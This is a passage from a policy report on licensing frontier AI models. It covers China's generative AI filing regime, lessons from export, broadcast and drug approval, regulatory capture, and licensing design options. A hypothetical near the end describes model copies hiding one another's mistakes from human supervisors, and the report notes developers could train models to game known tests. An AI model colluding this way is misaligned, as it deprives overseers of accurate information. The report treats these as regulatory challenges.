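The applications in the last column went through a lighter process. A company whose product uses an already filed model through an API only has to register with the local cyberspace office. A company that develops, fine-tunes or runs a model itself needs the full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. Registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026. Products already on the market must display the name and number of the filed model they use, or their own registration number.

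New filings rose from 238 in 2024 to 446 in 2025, and reached 497 in the first ten months of 2026. More companies may have applied, or officials may have become easier to satisfy. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost to companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China saw its technology and economy. If so, a change in that view could make filing harder again without any change to the Measures.

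### Provincial offices and waiting times

Companies apply through the cyberspace office of their province or city. Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices then test the models themselves, while others said that these offices only forward documents to the central CAC. Practice may differ between provinces.

Beijing had 296 filed services by 24 August 2026 (界面, *北京市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), about 27% of the national total at the end of that month. Shanghai had registered 211 applications under the lighter process by early August (TechNode, *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211*, 2026).

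City governments treat these numbers as an achievement. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing officials said that the city ranked first in the country and that "one-on-one" guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Local officials who want an AI industry in their city have a reason to help applicants pass, but the central CAC would probably take more of the blame for a politically embarrassing chatbot.

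The two-month average may leave out companies still adjusting their models, just as BIS's average leaves out pending export applications. The algorithm filing can take extra time. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that the filing takes from two to more than five months, though this is weaker evidence than official data would be.

Apple waited much longer to enter the market. It launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, but the service did not complete its Chinese filing until July 2026. Apple will reportedly offer it with Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The filing covered only iPhones, and Shanghai's regulator added tablets and laptops in November. Apple planned its first consumer release for December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops*).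 It is unclear when Apple applied, so its search for partners or US-China relations may explain more of the delay than the review does.

### What the CAC keeps to itself

The public can see a lot about the services that pass. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* describes data from the separate algorithm registry, which lists each tool's name, company, province, function and approval date. By April 2025 the data covered 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies. BIS publishes nothing comparable about American export licences.

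The CAC does not publish failed filings, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail. A company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again, sometimes perhaps for a long time. Like an export application returned without action, such a filing never appears as a refusal. Outsiders cannot see the test results or the changes officials demanded, so they cannot check whether similar models received similar treatment. Bit Wise found the process poorly formalised in 2024 and reported that one company's experience might differ from another's, or from what happened three months earlier.

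In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. This is not an approval rate, because the remaining models include both those that officials had held back and those whose makers had never applied. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the others would have been about 56%, but that figure would not be an approval rate either, for the same reason.

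There is little evidence on whether large or state-linked companies won approval earlier. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, the first group of approved chatbots opened to the public. It included services from Baidu and the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, but also from Baichuan, a start-up founded that April. Alibaba, which is much larger than Baichuan, followed about two weeks later. This order does not look like a simple preference for size, but measuring favouritism would require knowing when each company applied.

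There is somewhat better evidence that foreign technology makes approval harder. Yin and colleagues say that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign software services or overseas infrastructure. This claim is based on lawyers' experience, not a count of cases, but the CAC has an obvious motive, since those services fall outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls that China requires.

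### Competition under the filing regime

The filing regime has not limited the market to a few favoured companies. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and described a "free-for-all, not a central plan". This is evidence against the claim that any approval requirement will leave only a few large developers. It is weaker evidence that the regime places little burden on companies, because the registries leave out those that gave up or never applied. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may focus on business customers, or launch abroad while they wait.

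Competition may also have survived because the rules leave much of what developers do unregulated. A developer that does not offer a service to the public can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. Many small companies need only the lighter registration, which does not require the full tests. The Measures do not mention publishing model weights, but a company that uses published weights to run a public service in China needs its own filing.

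Updates may get less scrutiny than new services. Under the standard, a company should repeat its own safety assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing, although companies with filed services surely updated more than one model in that time. Some may have filed new versions as new services.

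## Which of these failures would AI licensing inherit?

Licensing of frontier models would probably suffer from the secrecy and political bargaining of export control, and its decisions would be less consistent than the FDA's. Officials would judge products that change after approval, using tests that cannot reliably predict rare disasters. Established developers would gain less than critics often claim if licences covered only the most expensive models, but companies that publish their models' weights would have good reason to object.

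### What caused the older failures

Much of the difference between the older regimes comes from what officials had to judge. Export officials judged a foreign buyer's intentions, spectrum officials a broadcaster's promises, and drug officials a drug's trial results. The table compares the conditions those regimes faced with those of frontier AI.

| | Export licences | Broadcast hearings | Drug approval | Frontier AI |
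|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Tens of thousands of applications a year | Several rivals for one channel | Fewer than 200 applications a year | A few developers |
| Who holds the evidence | Exporter, buyer and spy agencies | Applicants | Maker, which must hand over its data | Developer, plus some government testers |
| Is the product fixed? | Yes, but its use can change | No, owners could drop their promises | Yes | No |
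| Do tests predict harm? | Rarely | No | Fairly well for common harms | For some skills, but not for unforeseen harms |
| How fast does it date? | Quickly for chips | Slowly | Slowly | Within months |
| Does security justify secrecy? | Partly | No | No | Partly |

AI licensing would avoid the main problem of the broadcast hearings. Two companies can release similar models at the same time, so officials would not have to choose between them.

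Favouritism in AI licensing would be hard to detect because there are few frontier developers. Researchers can look for it in thousands of tariff decisions, but an AI licensing agency might decide only a few dozen frontier cases a year, each about a different model. Even if the agency published every file, outsiders would struggle to tell bias from real differences between the models.

### Does drug-style approval fit a frontier model?

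*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs and examines whether they hold for frontier AI. Carpenter is the political scientist whose model showed that an honest drug regulator could favour large firms by accident. He and Ezell stress that mandatory testing and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other, because firms test more carefully when approval depends on the results.

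A drug regulator knows what the product is, who makes it and which harms to look for. The molecule in the pharmacy is the same one patients took in the trials. Scientists have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate its probability. Companies would find it hard to sell a new medicine secretly, because they depend on doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it.

Frontier models meet few of these conditions. A developer or customer can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, or connect it to software that lets it carry out tasks by itself. Either change can make the model more dangerous than the version officials tested, so officials would need a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one.

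The risks are also harder to estimate. Testers may be unable to put a probability on a known danger, and there may be other dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests that regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Even a known danger can be hard to rule out. Suppose evaluators try 10,000 times to get instructions for a weapon from a model and never succeed. They can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If malicious users made a million similar attempts, as many as 300 could succeed, and attackers would also try methods the evaluators had missed. Drug trials also miss rare side effects because they test too few patients, but a side effect usually harms one patient at a time, which gives the regulator a chance to notice and respond.

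A model can also do harm before anyone approves it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will steal and use it, whereas a thief could run a stolen model immediately.

They consider the greatest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established warning signs of catastrophe, but say none of this proves that approval regulation is impossible for AI. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics. When it began in 1906, regulators had no power to block new drugs before sale.

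### Could approval follow the stages of development?

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. Its proposal is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and would apply to any model a company planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

Before training, the company would submit a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and evidence of its security, and the regulator would have to authorise the training run. During training, officials would monitor progress and list the requirements for release, while the company planned an experiment to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful company would receive a document stating how it could deploy the model and which safeguards it had to maintain.

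These checkpoints fit the way companies already build large models, and the regulator would have few models to examine because each costs so much to train. Checking security before training would also address part of Carpenter and Ezell's concern about theft. But officials would still need good tests at each checkpoint. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it will be hard to write requirements that guarantee a model is ready for release, and to design experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. It therefore agrees with Carpenter and Ezell about much of the problem, and differs mainly in being more hopeful about solving it.

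The proposal would also have officials use their discretion earlier, when they write separate requirements for each model. Two developers could therefore face different demands. Once the requirements were settled, the final decision would be fairly close to a fixed test.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had made an automatic flight-control system more powerful during development, and investigators found that key FAA officials were unaware of the change. An AI licensing agency could also miss important changes, especially since AI models change far more often than aircraft do.

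### Should officials approve models or their uses?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gathered experts to discuss what AI regulators could learn from drug approval. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), its report, concludes that FDA-style approval works best for particular applications. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays has a defined job, so evaluators can check whether it works and whom it might harm. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and nobody can list all the harms in advance. When asked whether AI needs its own FDA, many participants answered, "No, at least not in that exact form."

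Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, raised similar doubts about writing one standard for every use, and also considered how a regulator would handle updates. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and has begun to let makers seek advance approval for a plan of limited changes. Guha and colleagues thought the FDA's approach and timetable might not suit frontier models, which do far more than a medical device. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks it is broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but much harder to regulate the development of more capable systems.

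Requiring approval for particular uses of AI would do little about the dangers that led people to propose licensing. A criminal who uses a general-purpose model to break into computers will not submit that use for approval. Guha and colleagues suggest that governments might do better to control other steps towards the harm, such as access to laboratories and the materials for making pathogens. They found much the same pointers on creating a pandemic in Wikipedia as chatbots had given students in a 2023 experiment.

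That comparison is out of date, because models have become much more capable, particularly at hacking. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, quotes Anthropic's statement that frontier systems may "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Castro opposes mandatory approval but accepts this concern as legitimate. Hacking ability is also relatively easy to test, since evaluators can see whether a model breaks into a practice system. A licence limited to hacking would therefore be more practical than one covering every possible harm, but it would miss dangers legislators had not listed.

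AI Now also makes a good argument for starting before the tests are perfect. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If AI is similar, the tests are poor partly because no regulator has demanded better ones. The argument supports mandatory testing more strongly than a veto based on unreliable results. Carpenter and Ezell add that learning gradually is risky when an early mistake could be catastrophic.

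### Could a government enforce a licence?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued that malicious developers would train models without a licence. A government could require data centres to report customers who used a lot of computing power. But as training became cheaper, the government would have to watch more and more computers, including those in other countries.

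They pointed out that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for 60 days. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

A 44-fold fall in seven years means the cost halved about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million about eight and a half years later. The delay would be shorter if the cost of language models fell faster than that of image recognition did. The newest models have become more expensive, however, and *Certified Safe* put the cost of the most capable ones at over $100 million in 2024. Officials could therefore track the companies at the frontier even if they could not stop others eventually catching up.

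Whether a delay of a few years would be worth the trouble depends on the danger. Software companies could use the time to fix flaws that a more widely available model would find. Defences against an engineered virus might take longer than that to build.

Foreign developers are a more immediate problem. Castro argues that American users could still download open models from abroad, while American companies bore the burden of compliance. A licensing requirement could delay a dangerous ability if American companies were first to develop it, but would achieve much less once a foreign developer had published a similar model.

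Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build advanced models. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could enforce licensing, since a rule that everyone ignores does not keep out competitors. Both claims could be right if start-ups obeyed the rule while criminals and foreign developers did not, in which case licensing would reduce competition and do little for public safety.

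### Reasons to expect regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies rapid innovation, companies' information advantage over regulators and the concentration of resources as conditions that encourage regulatory capture, and finds all of them in AI. A licensing agency would deal repeatedly with the same few developers, need their help to understand new models and have trouble matching their expertise. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

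Repeated dealings with regulators can also improve a company's behaviour. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the officials who will review their next drug. AI developers would have a similar reason to cooperate, but the same relationship could make officials reluctant to embarrass a company they needed to work with.

AI Now describes another conflict of interest that drug regulators do not have. Evaluators need powerful computers to test a large model, and the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three also sell AI products that the agency would oversee, so it might have to test Google's model on Google's computers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA to recommend stronger oversight of AI, but it expressly leaves out the agency's political economy, so it offers little help with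 capture.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied how companies were trying to influence AI policy in the United States. In January and February 2024, they conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with academics, current and former congressional staff, and people from think tanks and other groups, most of them working in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

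| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

One form of agenda-setting was to warn that regulation would help China win an AI race. Most interviewees feared companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them played it down. One of the two thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost billions of dollars. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

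These numbers measure what informed outsiders considered important and cannot show how often lobbying changed a decision. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience. No American agency was licensing frontier models at the time, so the interviewees had not seen how developers would behave towards such an agency.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. Companies normally use such arguments to seek weaker rules. Both studies therefore suggest that developers would be more likely to press a licensing agency for easy tests and exemptions than for a high barrier against newcomers.

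### Reasons to expect excessive caution or political capture

An AI disaster would be visible, so officials might become too cautious for fear of blame, as critics say drug regulators do. They would find it easier to refuse a new model than to withdraw one already on sale, because existing users would know what they had lost. But they might fear blame for letting China overtake the United States, which would push them to approve models. Their caution could therefore change with the news even if the law and the evidence stayed the same.

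Developers also have rivals with money and access to officials. An AI company could report the dangers of a competitor's model, much as SpaceX complained to the FCC about EchoStar. Such a complaint might be both self-interested and correct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens could press a central regulator to restrict it. That pressure could make the agency too strict.

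Political leaders may have even more influence. Castro argues that once a company needs permission to release a model, technical decisions inevitably become political. The Cato Institute also opposes mandatory approval, but considers the informal American system of 2026 worse in some ways than formal licensing. A law could at least require published reasons, appeals and decisions based on specific risks.

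The FCC's record suggests that a statute, published reasons and court review would help only up to a point. The commission had all three, yet Skydance still made promises about CBS's news coverage while it needed approval for its merger.

In the United States, the evidence so far points more to political capture than to control by developers. The government restricted Anthropic's models against the company's wishes, and no one has publicly documented officials ignoring a dangerous result to please a developer. But excessive leniency would be harder to detect, because the government does not publish its reviews.

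### Would incumbents gain?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how established firms can use regulation to raise their rivals' costs. Critics suspected this motive when large companies began asking for rules in 2023. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed Altman's call for licensing shortly after the Senate hearing. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they would avoid new costs while competitors had to catch up.

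Their later behaviour fits this theory less well. Altman had stopped promoting licensing by 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI objected to making government-controlled releases permanent. If these companies had expected a large advantage from licensing, they would probably have kept asking for it. However, they may have found that a friendly administration offered them something better than a protected market.

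Anthropic continued to ask for government powers to block dangerous models. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The article suggests that even the restrictions on Anthropic's own models might advance this strategy by setting a precedent for licensing. That explanation is hard to test, because both favourable and unfavourable treatment would count as a success for the company. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would need to show that Anthropic's pressure had moved policy against the public interest.

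How much licensing favours large companies depends mostly on which models need a licence. Suppose an application costs $20 million in tests, staff and paperwork. That would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but double the cost for a start-up spending $20 million to improve an existing one. A licence limited to the most expensive models would therefore add little to the existing barrier to entry. But if the threshold stayed the same while training became cheaper, more small companies would need a licence each year.

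Guha and colleagues point to the pharmaceutical industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.1 billion. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. Frontier developers already do some of this testing, so a licence would add less than the full cost. China's experience is also somewhat reassuring. More than a thousand generative AI services have completed its filing process, although its tests are much less demanding than drug trials.

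Exempting small companies would protect competition, but could also exempt a dangerous newcomer. Guha and colleagues discuss a 2023 Senate bill that would have required only companies with many users and high sales to get licences. They point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint than other small firms. They cannot monitor users or withdraw a published model, so a licence requiring either would amount to a ban on open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that relying on a few closed models would expose thousands of applications to the same security flaw and give a few companies power over what chatbots may say.

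Safety advocates can reply that officials should review weights before publication because nobody can recall them once they are published. This is a good reason to apply a strict standard to the most dangerous models. Even so, the licence would favour companies that sell access to closed models over those that publish theirs, even if officials treated every applicant fairly.

Supporters of open models have also lobbied for their own interests. Wei and colleagues describe how the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been a senior government official, sought an exemption from the EU's AI Act. They are wary of many public accusations of capture, including some by Yann LeCun of Meta and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, because these accusations seemed self-serving. Supporters of open models have done well so far in the United States, where the White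 House's review framework excludes such models.

### Licences to train and licences to deploy

No country has a long record of licensing frontier models, so the ratings below are judgements based on how closely each licence would reproduce the conditions behind the older failures.

| Failure | Licence to train | Licence to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | High: plans contain trade secrets and there is no model for outsiders to examine | Moderate: outsiders can test a released model, but some official tests must stay secret |
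| Delay | Moderate: a review can overlap with planning | High: a finished model loses value quickly and needs frequent updates |
| Incumbent advantage | Low at first, but rising if the threshold stays fixed as training gets cheaper | Moderate overall, and high for open-weight developers |
| Political bargaining | Moderate: a developer can often use its computers for other work while it waits | High: the developer has already paid for training and wants to start selling |
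| Inconsistency | High: officials must rely on forecasts | Moderate for abilities they can test, high for other risks |

An application to train a model would reveal the company's methods, security and plans for its next product, so the agency would have good reason to keep most of it confidential. Officials would also have little experience to help them judge forecasts of what the model could do, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same plan. If the agency refused permission, nobody would find out whether the model would have been dangerous.

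Once officials had approved a model for deployment, independent researchers could test it and might find something the agency had missed. They have no similar way to check an export licence. The government would still have to keep some test questions and dangerous results secret.

Deployment reviews would take up a larger share of a model's competitive life than drug reviews take of a drug's patent life. If a model stays competitive for six months, a two-month review uses up a third of that period, while a ten-month drug review equals only about 7% of 12 years of patent protection. The loss would be smaller if every developer faced the same wait, but foreign companies would not face it, and an agency might review some American companies faster than others. Frequent updates would add further delays unless the agency let developers make minor changes without a new application.

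Delay would also increase political leaders' bargaining power. A developer waiting to release a model has already spent the money to train it, and may have promised customers or investors a launch date. It could lose more from waiting another month than from accepting a condition unrelated to safety. Even if the law allowed it to appeal, the model might be out of date before a court ruled.

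## Which designs would limit the failures, and at what cost?

Congress could make AI licensing decisions less secret and harder to trade for political favours by requiring written reasons, expiry dates and review by a court that can see the evidence. Drug, export and broadcast licensing offer some evidence on these safeguards, but nobody has tested them on AI models. Audits, incident reporting and liability would give officials fewer chances to favour particular companies. On their own, however, these measures would not let anyone block a model because of a danger the law did not list.

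### Criteria, reasons and publication

Published criteria make decisions more consistent and help newcomers. Anyone could check Sweden's mobile licences against the regulator's criteria, and a Chinese start-up can read the national standard before it applies. But applicants can game published criteria. American broadcasters promised to work full time at their stations because the FCC rewarded the promise, and a developer that knew a hacking test in advance could train its model to do badly on it. An agency can limit gaming by publishing the subjects and the pass mark but not the questions, as exam boards do.

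The choice of trusted partners needs less secrecy than the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Attackers would learn little from the criteria, and a bank that failed to get access could see whether its competitor had qualified under the same rule.

Written reasons let a company find mistakes in a decision and let outsiders notice favouritism. Anthropic said officials described their evidence against Fable only verbally, which made it hard to check. The FDA's file on eteplirsen, by contrast, showed both sides of the agency's internal dispute. Written reasons take staff time, and officials may write them mainly to survive a lawsuit. Such reasons also do little to stop a bad deal that officials are willing to defend, such as Skydance's with the FCC.

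Congress would therefore have to limit what officials may consider. An AI law could bar them from weighing a developer's prices, investments or political views, just as the FDA may not weigh a drug's price.

Publishing refusals would expose companies that misdescribe them, as drug companies often did, but it could also alert thieves and foreign spies that a dangerous model exists and who has it. An agency could reduce this risk by waiting to publish a refusal until the developer had changed or abandoned the model, much as software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. The agency could release totals of applications, refusals, withdrawals and pending cases immediately, with almost no risk to security.

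### Deadlines and expiry dates

A deadline does little unless missing it has a consequence, as exporters waiting for BIS have found. If applications were approved automatically once the deadline passed, an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through, or refuse every application it had not finished reviewing. Automatic refusal would let officials block a model by doing nothing.

Until Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States 60 days after its maker applied unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the thalidomide application for the FDA, restarted that period several times by declaring the application incomplete.

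The better default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose 2% of the models still under review at the deadline are dangerous. By the formula for approval thresholds, automatic approval is right only if releasing a dangerous model does less than 49 times as much harm as holding back a safe one (0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49). A minor update probably meets that condition, but a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus does not.

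Congress could instead make officials ask a judge for more time and explain what they still had to test. Delay would then require some effort from them, without allowing the release of an unexamined model. Any firm deadline might still lead to hurried reviews, as the disputed research on FDA deadlines suggests.

Expiry dates put the burden on the government to justify renewing a restriction. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model in an emergency, but a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

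Renewal can become a habit, though. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since, although by law it would otherwise have ended automatically. Requiring a new finding should make renewal harder, but only if somebody outside the department checks the finding.

Short expiry dates make less sense for licences than for restrictions. A one-year licence would let officials re-examine a model that had become more dangerous through new tools or further training. But each renewal would also give them leverage over the developer, much as early renewals gave the FCC leverage over ABC.

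### Who tests and who decides

Separating testers from deciders makes it harder for political leaders to change a result quietly. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, but the FAA decides whether to ground aircraft. The transport secretary must answer the board's recommendations in writing, so the public can see when officials reject them.

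Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and skilled staff, and do not depend on developers for money. The Federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

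Those contracts are also the plan's main weakness, because the centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic. Outsiders could tell whether the government had ignored the centres' findings only if the centres were allowed to publish them, or at least send them to Congress.

A panel of outside experts offers another check. In the aducanumab case, the panel's public vote exposed the FDA's decision to criticism but did not prevent it. Finding members would be harder for AI than for drugs, because many people who understand frontier models work for developers or hope to, and members would need security clearances to see some of the tests. Meetings also take time to arrange, so an agency would probably have to save the panel for disputed cases.

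The evidence for limiting reviewers' moves to industry comes mostly from patent examiners, who were more generous to firms that later hired them. A ban on joining any AI company would deter the experts an agency most needs, especially as developers can pay far more than the government. A narrower rule could stop reviewers from working for a developer for a year or two after judging its models. Some reviewers might still go easy on a developer in the hope of a job, but they would have to wait out that period before taking it.

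### Going to court

A judge can stop officials from using a licence to punish a company, as happened when a federal court blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's stations. Federal judges can do this even when the evidence is classified, because they can see it without a security clearance, although their clerks and the company's lawyers need one.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because few frontier developers could wait as long as Disney did for a ruling. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. They normally ask whether officials had a reasonable basis, so they are better at stopping open retaliation than at correcting an honest technical mistake. A developer that depends on government contracts may never sue.

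The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The override would be weak in practice because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally been able to reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

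### A refused model under two designs

Suppose a developer submits a model that would earn $5 million a day. Government testers run it 400 times on a copy of a water company's network, and it takes control 60 times (15%, against the agency's limit of 5%). But the testers have mistakenly left an administrator's password where the model can read it.

Under a design with secret criteria and no appeal, the developer receives a letter refusing approval on national security grounds. It does not know which test the model failed, so it cannot find the mistake. It spends 90 days making the model worse at every task that might be related to hacking, and then gets approval. The delay costs it $450 million in sales, and customers get a weaker product. An official could also hint that a discount for the government would help, and the developer could not tell whether the refusal was ever about safety.

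Under the other design, the agency has 30 days to decide and must give its reasons in writing. Developer staff with security clearances read the description of the test and spot the password. The testers repeat the test without the password, and the model succeeds four times in 400 (1%). The agency approves the model ten days after refusing it, a delay that costs the developer $50 million. If the agency had declined to repeat the test, a judge could have seen that it was relying on an error without knowing much about hacking.

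Suppose there was no password and the danger was real. Both designs keep the model off the market. The open design tells the developer what to fix, but also lets the developer train the model to fail on that kind of network without making it any safer. The testers would then have to pay for new networks for the next attempt.

The designs differ most when the danger is new. Suppose the model passes every test, but testers notice that when several copies work together, they hide one another's mistakes from human supervisors. No published criterion covers this. Officials with secret criteria can still refuse the license, but under the open design a judge might overturn a refusal unless the law let officials refuse over dangers it had not listed.

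Congress could allow such refusals for a limited time if officials described the danger in writing and set a criterion for it before extending the ban. But a strict 60-day limit would have let thalidomide onto the American market, because the reports of birth defects came after the 60 days would have ended.

### Tools that leave less to officials

With a fixed-test permit, any model that passes gets approval. Officials would have almost no chance to favour a friend or extract a promise, and developers could plan. Developers would instead lobby the people who write the test, although an easier test would help their competitors too. The model whose copies hide one another's mistakes would get its permit, because the agency could not refuse it.

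Registration and incident reporting interfere least with developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to file its name, owners and contact details each year and pay a fee, and officials could not reject a complete filing. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident count even if no harm has occurred, so the government could learn of trouble early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let officials set the thresholds that determine which developers must report. The government would need some other power to act on the reports it receives.

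Mandatory audits can check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, and whether that plan is good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed their plans, but a company with a poor plan could still pass. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a private organisation to judge the quality of the plan and report at least every six months.

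Because the government would license these private auditors, much of the discretion would move to choosing them. An official would have to find that an applicant was independent of the industry and that every part of its method was adequate. A president who wanted to hurt a developer could pressure its auditor, but this would be slower and less direct than refusing to license a model.

Developers would have an easier route to influence, because they would choose and pay the auditors. The bill requires officials to write conflict-of-interest rules and to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But only a handful of companies would be large enough to need an auditor, so an auditor that lost a single client could lose much of its business. The bill also protects auditors from most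 lawsuits, which may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work but removes one reason to be careful.

Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, went further in his 2025 framework for private governance. He proposed letting developers choose to join a government-licensed private regulator in return for protection from many lawsuits. His plan would keep politicians further from individual models, but it would weaken liability, and regulators may be lenient to attract members.

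Liability covers unforeseen dangers but deters too little when the damage could bankrupt the developer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but a developer worth $10 billion would expect to lose only $10 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. Cover of $50 billion would cost at least $50 million a year if the insurer priced the risk correctly, and the insurer would want to inspect the developer's safeguards. But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base a price. If the law barred a developer from releasing a model without cover, an insurer that refused cover would in effect be refusing a licence, without having to give reasons or face an appeal.

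In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would help most with ordinary injuries whose damages developers can afford to pay.

Auctioning permission to release models would make the safety problem worse. Suppose two developers each expect to earn $1 billion from a model. One spends $200 million on safeguards, so it can bid up to $800 million. The other spends nothing on safeguards and can bid the full $1 billion, so it wins.

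### Bills and state laws

California and New York have disclosure laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither state requires permission to release a model. In spring 2026, Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315, a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

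Some federal bills would require testing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy test models above a set level of computing power before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed in July 2026 that developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

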